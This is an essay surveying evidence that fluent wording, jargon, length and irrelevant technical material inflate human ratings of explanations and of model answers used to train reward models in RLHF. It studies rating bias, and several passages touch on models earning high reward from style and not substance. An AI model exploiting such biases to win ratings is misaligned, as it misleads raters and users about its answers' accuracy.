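# How fluency and technical jargon inflate human ratings of model answers

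## How people rate model answers, and what counts as inflation

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, ask people to rate the models' answers. The raters may be paid crowdworkers, hired specialists, or members of the public who vote on a website. Developers use the ratings to compare models and to train new ones. Judging an answer about tax law or kidney disease properly takes either expertise or lengthy research, and many raters have neither the knowledge nor the time, but they can always see how the answer is worded. Fluency (how easily a text reads) and jargon (specialist vocabulary that a lay reader doesn't know or only half knows) are particularly suspected of inflating ratings. Psychologists ran experiments on both before chatbots existed, and other researchers have since looked for similar effects in ratings of model answers.

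### The rating formats

In the simplest format, a rater reads an answer and gives it a single score for overall quality, say from 1 to 5. In another common format, the rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers can also ask raters separate questions about errors, such as whether the answer contains a factual mistake or goes off topic.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used two of these formats on the same answers. One group of crowdworkers scored each answer overall from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request, with a yes or no for each kind. Raters saw two answers at a time but judged each separately, because earlier work had found that people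 agree most when they see several answers and give each an absolute score.

Single scores depend on how lenient the rater is, so the same answer might get a 4 from one person and a 3 from another. Choosing between two answers avoids this problem, but it produces a winner even when both are bad, and it doesn't record the rater's reason. Asking separate questions about an answer gives more information but takes more work, and raters agree more on some questions than on others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Hosking and colleagues measured 0.94 for refusals, which are easy to spot, and 0.64 for factual errors, which raters have to check.

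Raters also don't reliably judge separate qualities separately. As an attention check, the researchers included answers that the same model had written to a different request. These answers were off topic but no more likely to be false, and the instructions told raters to judge facts in absolute terms. Raters still marked them down on factuality. The researchers suspect that people quickly form an opinion of the whole answer, which then affects all their other ratings. If so, style can influence ratings even when the question is only about accuracy.

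### From choices to scores, and from scores to training

A collection of recorded choices is called preference data. Each record holds a request, two candidate answers and a label for the preferred one. To turn such records into scores, researchers commonly use the Bradley-Terry rule, which gives each answer a number r and ties the numbers to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

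If the two scores are equal, the rule predicts an even split. If A's score is 1 higher, it predicts that raters will pick A about 73% of the time, and if A's score is 2 higher, about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions.

In a public ranking, each model has a single r, and an algorithm finds the values that best fit all the votes. A reward model is a language model adapted to take a request and an answer and output r. Developers train it on preference data, adjusting it until the chosen answer in each record tends to score above the rejected one. It can then score answers that no person has read.

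That ability makes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) practical. The language model writes several answers to a request, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. People could not compare this many answers themselves, since sixteen answers to one request already make 120 pairs, and training runs through thousands of requests. But the language model is then trained to raise the reward model's scores, and those scores may reflect whatever raters overvalued when they made the preference data.

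### How much of training still rests on human ratings

Human ratings probably shape models less than they used to, though nobody outside the laboratories can say by how much. Developers don't need a rater where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, uses fixed rules or test cases for tasks that are easy to verify (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), and polished wording doesn't help an answer pass such checks. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the chip company NVIDIA put the smaller of those two models through only two stages after its initial training: imitation of example answers, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Raters' preferences can still influence a model indirectly. NVIDIA refreshed its chat examples with answers from other companies' models (Qwen, Kimi and Gemma), and imitation could pass on any stylistic habits that raters had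 rewarded in those models.

Explanations, advice and most ordinary writing have no such test. *DeepSeek-V4* describes RLHF with a good deal of human annotation as the traditional approach for these. DeepSeek replaced the reward model that outputs only a number with the language model itself, which judges answers using rubrics. The company reports needing only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

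A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular request, covering for example factual correctness, tone and presentation. Whether it avoids the influence of raters' tastes depends on where the criteria come from. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes the rubric and another applies it, and both are trained to reproduce recorded preferences. If those preferences, whether from people or machines, favoured jargon, training would reward the first model for writing a rubric that favours "technical depth".

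The same holds for machine judges that reason in words. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) argues that such judges generalise better than Bradley-Terry reward models and are harder to exploit with answers that score well without being good. Yet NVIDIA's engineers trained their judge to match given preference rankings and helpfulness scores, and part of the data came from votes by visitors to Arena, a public chatbot-comparison site. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows this recipe. Its judge weighs the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. The engineers also adjust the reward for length and add a bonus for concise, good answers, mainly to stop answers from growing longer and costlier. They mention no such correction for jargon or a confident tone.

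The companies with the strongest models disclose little about their use of human ratings. Anthropic engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Google used human-preference data in the later training of the Gemini 3 Pro family, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. Neither company gives an amount or a share. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists synthetic data, user interactions, and material from vendors and experienced professionals, but does not mention preference ratings. The omission is weak evidence about OpenAI's practice, since the European Union's form for these summaries has no question about ratings.

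Developers still use human ratings to train some leading models in 2026, partly by using them to train the automated judges that do most of the rating. Human ratings seem to matter most for answers that no program can check, many of which are also hard for people to check.

### What counts as inflation

A feature of an answer inflates its rating if adding the feature raises the rating while the answer's accuracy and usefulness stay the same.

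Inflation from jargon is hard to test for because a rater may prefer a technical answer for its content. Suppose someone asks why bread goes stale. One answer reads: "The starch in the crumb slowly firms up again after baking. Warming the loaf softens it for a while." Another reads: "Staling reflects starch retrogradation, which is fastest at refrigerator temperature, so keep the loaf out of the fridge." A rater who picks the second answer may have been impressed by the word "retrogradation". But that answer also includes advice on storing bread that the first one lacks, which is a good reason to prefer it. Even a thousand such choices wouldn't show whether jargon raised the ratings if answers with more jargon also tend to contain more facts.

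To test whether wording inflates ratings, researchers can keep an answer's content fixed and change only the wording. One version might say that starch "slowly firms up again" and the other that it "undergoes retrogradation", with the same advice about the fridge in both. If raters score the second version higher, that advice cannot be the reason. Researchers call two such versions a counterfactual pair. The content never matches perfectly, though. "Retrogradation" is more exact than "firms up" and gives the reader a term to look up, so a food chemist might find that version slightly more useful. A careful study has to keep such differences small or measure them.

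A clear answer that a reader can follow and act on is more useful to that reader, so a higher rating for it is justified. Ease of reading inflates a rating only when it leads the reader to overestimate some other quality of the answer, such as its accuracy or completeness. To show inflation, a study needs to measure something besides the rating, such as whether the answer is correct or whether people do better at a task after reading it.

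The Bradley-Terry rule provides a way to measure inflation. Suppose both versions of the bread answer have the same real quality q, and jargon adds a bonus b to the score. The qualities cancel, and raters pick the jargon version with probability σ(b). If they pick it 60% of the time, b is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A plain answer would then need a real quality advantage of 0.41 to be picked half the time against one with jargon. When both answers are equally full of jargon, the bonus cancels too, so inflation distorts a comparison only when the answers differ in the feature. A reward model fitted to ordinary choices receives no label that separates q from b. The 60% is also an average, so it could mean that every rater leans slightly towards jargon, or that a fifth of them always pick it while the rest choose at random.

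Researchers can have each person judge both versions (a within-subjects design), or have each person judge only one and compare the groups (a between-subjects design). A within-subjects design needs far fewer participants because it cancels out differences in how leniently people rate. Suppose scores vary from person to person with a standard deviation of 1 point, and jargon raises scores by 0.2 points. A between-subjects experiment needs nearly 800 people for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If a person's two scores correlate at 0.5, a within-subjects experiment needs about 200.

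The drawback of within-subjects designs is that people who see both versions can spot the difference. They may guess what the experiment is about and correct for it, or give weight to a word they would otherwise have read past. Within-subjects and between-subjects designs also correspond to different situations outside the laboratory. A rater choosing between two answers makes a within-subjects judgement every time, whereas a user deciding whether to trust a single reply has nothing to compare it with. An effect that appears in one design may not appear in the other.

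### Fluency, jargon, assertiveness and length

Studies of model answers use "fluency" in two senses. For Hosking and colleagues, an answer fails on fluency if it contains bad grammar or spelling mistakes. By that standard, nearly everything a modern model writes is fluent. Hosking and colleagues found such errors in fewer than 1% of the answers they examined and dropped the category from their next experiment. Psychologists mean processing fluency, which is how easily a reader takes in a text. A reader can struggle with a grammatically flawless insurance contract yet easily understand "me no like soup." From here on, "fluency" means processing fluency, the sense that matters for ratings now that grammar hardly varies between models.

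Jargon is technical vocabulary. Assertiveness is how confidently an answer is worded, whether or not it is accurate, and length is how much text it contains. Any of these can change without the others. For example, "Starch retrogradation may conceivably play some part" is technical but tentatively worded, while "It's the starch, full stop" is assertive, short and free of jargon.

Assertiveness, complexity and length tend to vary together in real answers, and asking a model to change its tone isn't enough to separate them. Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to be either cautious and uncertain or authoritative, and either to use simple words or to write like an expert, with long words and technical terms. A separate group of raters confirmed that the instructions worked, but people also found the simple answers less assertive and the cautious answers less complex. The cautious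 answers tended to be shorter too, and the share in which the model refused the request rose from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers left refusals out of their main comparison because annotators find them harder to interpret. The expert instruction asked for long words and technical terms together, so it can't isolate the effect of jargon. Public rankings have the same problem and address it with style control, a statistical method that estimates how features such as length affect the votes and removes that effect.

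Hosking and colleagues suggest that raters look for shortcuts and rely on superficial properties such as fluency and linguistic complexity. These two properties can conflict. Adding "retrogradation" to the bread answer makes it harder to read. That should lower the answer's rating if ease of reading raises ratings, but the word should raise it if technical vocabulary does. Experiments support both effects, and psychologists have found that jargon can make an explanation more satisfying to readers while making it less comprehensible to them.

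Perhaps fluency raises ratings because the answer feels easy to read, while jargon raises them because the writer seems knowledgeable. The effects may also depend on who is reading, or on whether the question is about truth, quality or understanding. If fluency and jargon do work separately, an answer could benefit from both by using a few impressive words in smooth sentences.

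## Easy-to-read statements and needlessly long words

### Colour, repetition and rhyme

Rewording a text nearly always changes its meaning a little, so the cleanest tests of fluency keep the words the same and change how easy they are to see. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates whether 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true. Half the statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read on the white background, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones significantly more often. This is inflation in the strict sense, because the colour of a statement has no bearing on whether it is true.

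The effect of colour contrast on judged truth was tiny, at about 0.13 standard deviations. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies to try to reproduce a 2008 finding that a clear statement seems truer when it follows several hard-to-read ones. They preregistered one of the studies, meaning that they fixed the plan before collecting data. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours had made reading easier, but didn't judge them truer, whether or not the switch in contrast was unexpected. Aktepe and Heck then combined their results with the published ones and concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

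The effect of repetition has much better support. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported it in 1977. As De keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) describe that experiment, participants rated trivia statements in three sessions two weeks apart, with some statements repeated each time among new ones. Participants found the repeated statements more credible over the sessions.

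In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies, with 31,184 participants, of whether repetition makes statements seem truer. After correcting for a shortage of small studies with null results, they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of repeated statements would be higher than one of new statements about 60% of the time. The equivalent figure from Reber and Schwarz's study of text colour is about 54%.

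The repetition effect depends heavily on what people do when they first read a statement. It was 0.47 when they only read the statement and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting it was. When they judged its truth straight away, the effect fell to 0.10, which is not clearly different from zero. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the effect disappears when people concentrate on accuracy. General warnings that some statements might be false made no measurable difference in the pooled data.

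The 0.10 describes people's second judgement of a statement, so it may be less encouraging than it looks for raters of model answers, who judge from the first reading. Ye and colleagues raise the possibility that some people just remember their first verdict and repeat it. How easily the statement read could have swayed that first verdict.

Rhyme comes closer to the choices a writer makes. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) point out that American students judge the familiar saying "opposites attract" more accurate than a newly written sentence making the same claim. For their rhyme experiment they therefore collected 30 rhyming aphorisms that participants didn't know and made an unrhymed version of each by replacing the last word with a synonym, according to The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*. *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, 2000) reports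 that participants judged "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" to describe human behaviour more accurately than the version ending in "unmasks". The advantage shrank when the researchers cautioned people to separate an aphorism's poetic qualities from its meaning.

Rhyme presumably makes a line easier to take in, but the experiment can't rule out other explanations. "Unmasks" may simply be a slightly worse word than "reveals", and readers may assume that the writer of a well-phrased line thought carefully about it.

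### How ease becomes a sign of truth

Psychologists usually explain these results by arguing that people take ease of reading as a sign of truth. A student who reads "Osorno is in Chile" in dark blue finds the sentence easy to read, but doesn't trace that ease to the colour. The student doesn't know where Osorno is, and so has little else to judge the statement by. Ease seems like a sign of truth because, in ordinary life, claims that are easy to take in are often ones we have heard before or that fit what we know, and those are more often true.

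On this account, it shouldn't matter where the ease comes from. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists sources including contrast, handwriting, print fonts, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. Relying on ease can be reasonable, but it misleads readers when something irrelevant, such as the font, produces the ease and they don't correct for it.

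Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, tested how hard-to-read text affects ratings of its writer when the cause of the difficulty is obvious. In one experiment, 51 Stanford students read an applicant's essay in either an ordinary font or a hard-to-read italic one, then rated the applicant's intelligence from 1 to 7. The hard-to-read font lowered the average rating from 4.50 to 4.04. In another, 27 students read either a normal printout of an essay or one printed when the department's printer was low on toner. The low-toner text was also hard to read, but its faint, streaky print had an easily recognized cause. Students who read it gave the applicant an average rating of 5.0, compared with 4.0 from those who read the normal printout.

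Oppenheimer's explanation is that readers blamed the printer for their difficulty and then overcorrected. That fits the account, although 27 people is a very small sample for such a surprising reversal. The font experiment complicates the idea that readers don't notice the source of their difficulty. Oppenheimer interviewed five participants afterwards, and they knew that the experimenter had chosen the font but evidently didn't allow for its influence on their ratings.

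People seem to learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) trained participants on statements whose ease was related to their truth. When the easier statements were more likely to be false, participants later judged easy statements *less* true. Training with colour contrast even carried over to statements that were easy because participants had seen them before. A rater who had met many smoothly written wrong answers might therefore come to distrust smooth writing, though the pattern in Unkelbach's training was unusually clear.

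Repetition is the best-supported of these effects, but it also has a rival explanation, which psychologists call referential theory. On this theory, reading a statement activates the ideas it mentions and strengthens the links between them in memory, so the statement seems truer because it fits together better with what the reader has stored. Ye and colleagues found that repeating a statement's gist in different words raised belief at least as much as repeating it verbatim, so the effect doesn't depend on seeing the same words again. Fluency and referential theory can both explain that result. But if memory links account for much of the effect, the large literature on repetition is weaker evidence about easy wording than its size suggests, and the case for fluency depends more on colour and rhyme, where the evidence is thinner.

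### Needlessly long words

Writers often make their texts harder to read on purpose. When Oppenheimer polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted changing the words in an essay to make it sound more valid or intelligent. He ran five experiments, including the font and toner ones, to test whether this strategy works.

In the first experiment, 71 students each read one excerpt from a personal statement for graduate study in English. Oppenheimer made two harder versions with Microsoft Word's thesaurus. One replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest listed synonym, where a suitable one existed, and the other replaced every third such word. In the hardest version, "the shape and the meaning of the novel" became "the character and the connotation of the narrative". Students decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence, and Oppenheimer combined these into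 a score from −7 (reject) to 7 (admit). The original excerpts averaged 0.67, the moderately complex ones −0.17 and the most complex −2.1.

Replacing words mechanically from a thesaurus produces clumsy sentences, so the students may have been marking down bad prose. Oppenheimer's next two experiments addressed this possibility in different ways. In one, 39 students read a paragraph of Descartes in one of two published translations. Those who read the harder translation rated the author as less intelligent, both when they knew he was Descartes (5.6 against 6.5) and when they didn't (4.0 against 4.7). But the harder translation may also have been a worse one.

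The third experiment answers the objection better because it used the thesaurus to simplify a text. Oppenheimer took a sociology dissertation abstract with unusually many long words and replaced those of nine or more letters with short synonyms where he could. If mechanical substitution spoils a text, this should have lowered the ratings, but the 85 student participants rated the simplified abstract's author more intelligent, at 4.80 against 4.26 for the original.

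Oppenheimer also tested whether difficulty explained the lower ratings. He used a mediation analysis, which checks whether the link between two things weakens after accounting for a third. In the first experiment, the correlation between complexity and admission ratings weakened from −0.24 to −0.14 after he accounted for how hard students had found the passage. The results of the Descartes and sociology experiments were in the same direction, but the mediation wasn't statistically reliable in either.

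The main results are weaker than the paper's confident conclusion suggests. Oppenheimer reports them as passing the usual 5% threshold, but his test statistics correspond to two-sided p-values of about 0.09 for the admissions essays, 0.06 for Descartes and 0.10 for the font. Some of the comparisons pass only as one-sided tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction. The five experiments still provide some evidence for the effect because they came out as predicted, and the correlation in the first passes the two-sided test. It would be unwise to rely on the exact effect sizes.

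None of this research was really about jargon, either. "Connotation" is longer than "meaning", but it's an ordinary English word, and it adds nothing in that sentence. Oppenheimer says that a long word may help when it is the most precise one available, and that experts might read their own field's jargon easily and distrust a writer who avoids it. His participants were students at a selective university, who could probably work out what the inflated sentences meant. Readers who can't work out the meaning may be unable to tell that the complexity is needless.

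### Trustworthy or intelligent

A more recent study of scientific writing, *From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024), complicates the advice to keep things simple. It used summaries from *PNAS*, a general science journal that asks authors to explain the significance of their work to non-specialists. Markowitz had OpenAI's GPT-4 write its own version from each paper's abstract, following the journal's instructions. GPT-4 used common words more often than the scientists had. Markowitz picked the pairs that differed most in their use of common words and asked members of the public, who weren't expected to know the topic, to rate the scientist behind each summary from 1 to 7.

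In the first experiment, 274 people each read three summaries drawn from five pairs. In the second, 250 people each read five drawn from twenty pairs. The average ratings were as follows:

| Rating of the scientist | First experiment: simple | First experiment: original | Second experiment: simple | Second experiment: original |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trustworthy | 4.70 | 4.42 | 4.71 | 4.64 |
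| Credible | 4.72 | 4.47 | 4.81 | 4.73 |
| Intelligent | 5.00 | 5.15 | 5.07 | 5.24 |

The simple summaries made scientists seem more trustworthy and credible in the first experiment, but in the second those differences were too small to be reliable. The simple summaries also made scientists seem slightly less intelligent, and this effect was statistically reliable in both experiments. So the most repeatable effect on readers' opinion of the scientist was unfavorable to simple writing, contrary to Oppenheimer's result.

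Markowitz's results may differ from Oppenheimer's partly because the long words in the *PNAS* summaries weren't needless. Technical terms in a real summary often carry meaning, and readers may take them as evidence that the scientist knows a difficult subject. Oppenheimer suggests that readers might expect more complexity from a dissertation than from an admissions essay, but his own dissertation experiment still favoured the simpler version. Markowitz also asked about intelligence, credibility and trustworthiness together, which may have encouraged people to distinguish them. On the narrower question of how intelligent a scientist seems, Markowitz's evidence is stronger because he preregistered both experiments, used many more people and texts, and got the same result twice.

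Readers of the simple versions also understood more. In the second experiment, they wrote more accurate summaries, as graded by two language models that didn't know which version each person had read. Their advantage on a multiple-choice question wasn't reliable. Some of the higher ratings for simple writing may therefore be deserved. But the two versions could differ in substance as well as wording, because GPT-4 worked from the abstract alone while the scientists knew the whole study.

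The answer thus depends partly on what raters are asked. Plain wording can make a writer seem more honest but slightly less clever. A rater asked only which of two answers is better must decide, probably without thinking about it, how much each impression counts. Explanations add a further complication, because irrelevant neuroscience can make them more satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) argue in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* that jargon can do this by seeming to fill gaps.

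Experiments on jargon mostly find that it hurts the communicator or has little effect. Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, tested 650 people and found that jargon made scientific information harder to process, which made readers more resistant to persuasion. *Effects of Jargon and Source Accent on Receptivity to Science Communication* describes a similar experiment with speech. Jargon made both a standard American speaker and a Hispanic-accented one harder to follow, but it made only the accented speaker seem less credible.

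*Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks, 2025) found that avoiding jargon didn't make readers overconfident. Some researchers have worried that it would, through what they call the easiness effect: readers of a simple text overestimate how well they understand the subject and see less need for an expert. The study gave 1,192 people a text with varying amounts of jargon and asked how far they agreed with it, how certain they were, whether they wanted to consult an expert, and what they thought of the author. Avoiding jargon made the author seem more honest and better-intentioned, without the loss of perceived expertise that earlier work had reported.

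Fick and colleagues also found that fluency mediated the link between jargon and credibility, meaning that jargon affected what readers thought of the author partly by changing how easy the text felt to read. Measures of how well readers thought they could judge the topic did not mediate the link. The fluency result is some of the better evidence that fluency matters in connected prose. However, mediation analysis can't establish causation here, because readers who already like an author may also report finding the text easy.

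### Hard-to-read text and careful thinking

If ease makes people less critical, difficulty might make them more critical, and anyone collecting ratings could improve them by using a harder-to-read font. Alter and colleagues (2007) reported a large effect of this kind in *Overcoming Intuition*. They gave 40 Princeton students three short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of the students who read the problems in a clear font, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in small, pale italics.

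Alter and colleagues argued that students who struggled to read the problems judged them to be hard, and so checked their first answer. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found that hard-to-read fonts had no effect on how many problems people solved. They also looked for a benefit among people of different cognitive ability and in different settings, and found none. People took slightly longer with the hard-to-read fonts, but they apparently spent the extra time reading the words.

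This undermines the hope that making answers unpleasant to read would make raters more accurate. Ease of reading may still raise belief, since someone can find a hard-to-read claim less convincing without examining it more closely. In that case, the difficult font has replaced one irrelevant influence with another.

### From single statements to long answers

Most of the truth experiments used single sentences that participants could neither check nor reason about, such as "Osorno is in Chile." A model's answer of several hundred words gives raters steps to follow, examples to test and sometimes contradictions to spot, so ease of reading could affect their ratings less. It could also affect them more if raters get tired and stop checking.

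The experiments with longer passages are closer in format to model answers, but participants rated the author. Oppenheimer's excerpts ran to as many as 253 words and GPT-4's summaries to about 120. A reader can think a scientist is trustworthy without accepting a false statement in the scientist's summary. None of these passages came in both a correct and an incorrect version, so the ratings can't show whether smooth writing makes people more likely to accept errors.

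*Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* cites earlier work that found the truth effect reliably only when people saw easy and difficult statements together. Ye and colleagues found no clear difference between within-subjects and between-subjects designs, but only five of their 366 effect sizes came from between-subjects comparisons, too few to settle the question. If the effect does depend on contrast, ease of reading should influence a rater comparing a clear answer with a laboured one more than a user who sees a single reply.

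Even small effects could enter preference data. If raters chose the easier to read of two equally good answers 54% of the time, no individual rater would notice. Researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the preference from about 1,200 choices, and a reward model may learn from far more. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, that preference corresponds to a difference of about 0.16 in the reward model's scores. But the 54% comes from the colour experiment, and nobody in these studies measured how often raters prefer the easier of two equally accurate model answers that differ only in how easily they read.

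## Irrelevant neuroscience and meaningless mathematics in explanations

When Oppenheimer used a thesaurus to replace plain words with longer synonyms, readers thought less of the writer. Psychologists have also tested adding technical material that contributes nothing to the point, and this has mostly raised ratings. In the best-known experiments, from *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and three colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings.

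### Good and circular explanations

The 2008 experiments used 18 psychological phenomena and four explanations of each. Two explanations were good, meaning that they gave a reason for the phenomenon, and two were circular, meaning that they restated it without giving a cause or mechanism. One good and one circular explanation also included some neuroscience that added nothing to the logic. Participants rated how satisfying they found an explanation on a scale from −3 to 3.

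One of the phenomena was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. Someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people know it, when the true figure is 50%. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The circular explanation, quoted in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015), was that the curse happens because people make "more mistakes when they have to judge the knowledge of others", which only restates the finding. The neuroscience versions first attributed the curse to "the frontal lobe brain circuitry known to be involved in self-knowledge", then gave the good or the circular explanation. Naming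 a part of the brain doesn't explain why people misjudge what others know.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2008 study tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups could tell good explanations from circular ones. Väth and colleagues give the average ratings as 0.88 for the good explanations and −0.28 for the circular ones. Adding neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of circular explanations, but not experts' ratings. Experts also found good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was added. A little training didn't protect the students, who were drawn to the irrelevant material even more than the novices were.

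A rise on a satisfaction scale is hard to interpret. An early commentary on the paper, Discover's *Critiquing a Classic*, says it's impossible to tell whether the effect is large or small. It also warns readers against liking the result for confirming what they already believed. Later experiments made it possible to judge the effect's size by comparing it with the effect of having a real explanation at all.

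### Longer texts and better-hidden circularity

Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) acknowledge in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* that the 2008 explanations with neuroscience were always longer than those without it. Readers might have rated them higher because of their length. This would fit earlier findings, listed in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, that people prefer explanations that are longer, name more causes, or attach an empty label to the thing they are meant to explain.

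Fernandez-Duque and colleagues noticed a subtler problem, which is that readers may have missed the circularity because of how the sentences were arranged, regardless of how they viewed neuroscience. In the plain circular version, "because" leads straight into a restatement of the finding, so the circularity is easy to see. In the neuroscience version, "because" leads to the frontal lobe, and the restatement comes afterwards in a separate sentence. This would also explain why the neuroscience had helped only the circular explanations.

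They therefore left each explanation intact and added the irrelevant material at the end. Across four experiments with 385 students, irrelevant neuroscience still raised ratings, and in the first experiment it did so for both good and circular explanations. It raised them more than irrelevant material from social science or other natural sciences did. Students who did well on tests of analytical thinking were just as susceptible.

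The comparison with other sciences doesn't completely dispose of length. As Weisberg and colleagues point out, social science tacked onto an explanation may have seemed more out of place than neuroscience did, and so lowered the ratings it was supposed to leave alone. For their own experiment they changed length in both directions. They padded the plain explanations with empty psychological wording, and cut the neuroscience explanations down to match the short plain ones. More than 300 students and online workers each rated explanations of four phenomena, again from −3 to 3. The average ratings were:

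| Explanations compared | Higher-rated kind | Lower-rated kind | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Good and circular | 0.58 | −0.13 | 0.71 |
| With and without neuroscience | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Long and short | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Length and irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings independently and by about the same amount. The neuroscience raised them roughly a third as much as an actual explanation did. It seems to me that readers weren't completely fooled, but an increase of that size could easily decide which of two explanations of similar quality they rated higher.

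The neuroscience did little for explanations of one of the four phenomena, the attentional blink, in which people miss the second of two things shown in quick succession. There, the neuroscience was in a separate first sentence, and readers in a later experiment complained that the explanation mentioned frontal areas without relating them to the blink. Irrelevant material may be more persuasive when a writer makes it part of the reasoning.

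### Brain vocabulary and brain pictures

In another of the 2015 experiments, Weisberg and colleagues tested the effect of jargon. One group read explanations that mentioned the brain in ordinary language, such as "brain scans" and "visual area". A second group read versions with as many technical terms as possible, such as "fMRI scans" (which track blood oxygen in the brain) and "parietal lobe". Explanations with neuroscience received an average rating of 0.29, compared with −0.03 for those without it, but technical terms raised ratings no more than plain mentions of the brain did.

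With about 85 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the terms, and the ratings without neuroscience came from the earlier experiment. Even so, unfamiliar vocabulary doesn't seem to be the main reason people like these explanations. They apparently like the idea that the brain is involved. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues suggest that people regard the brain as the best explanation of anything mental, which fits their finding that other sciences worked less well. However, a follow-up study that Väth and colleagues cite found a similar preference in several sciences for explanations that refer to more basic processes. If so, irrelevant chemistry might improve the ratings of an answer about biology.

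At first, brain images seemed to have an even stronger influence. McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, gave 156 students three invented news articles with faulty reasoning. One concluded that watching television improves mathematical ability, because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with text alone. Students agreed most that the reasoning made sense when the article had a brain image. In another experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article about detecting lies with brain scans. Those who saw it with a brain image agreed more with its conclusion, by 0.40 standard deviations.

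Farah and Hook objected in 2013 that the pictures in the television article differed in information as well as appeal. The bar graph showed only that total activity in the temporal lobe was similar, whereas the brain image showed activity in similar places within it. The brain image was therefore slightly better evidence for the article's claim and might have partly deserved a higher rating.

More importantly, the result didn't hold up. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the lie-detection experiment ten times, with 1,971 people in all. Across these experiments and the original, the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.26 in the original alone. The 95% confidence interval for the combined estimate ran from 0.00 to 0.14, so the true effect may be zero.

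Michael and colleagues also repeated the 2008 experiment on neuroscience text, using only the bad explanations. Adding the text raised ratings in all five attempts, by between 0.16 and 0.45 points on a seven-point scale, with about 800 people taking part in total. When these results were pooled with the original, the rise was 0.40 points. The team suggests that the pictures added little because the lie-detection article already discussed the brain. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also found that adding brain images to neuroscience text made no difference.

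### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who moved into social science, suspected that researchers there held mathematics in too much awe. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One was about food sharing among foragers and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. To one abstract, chosen at random, he added a sentence with an equation described as a mathematical model of "sequential effects". The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

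The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average, but this depended on what the readers had studied:

| Field of degree | Readers | Advantage of the equation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

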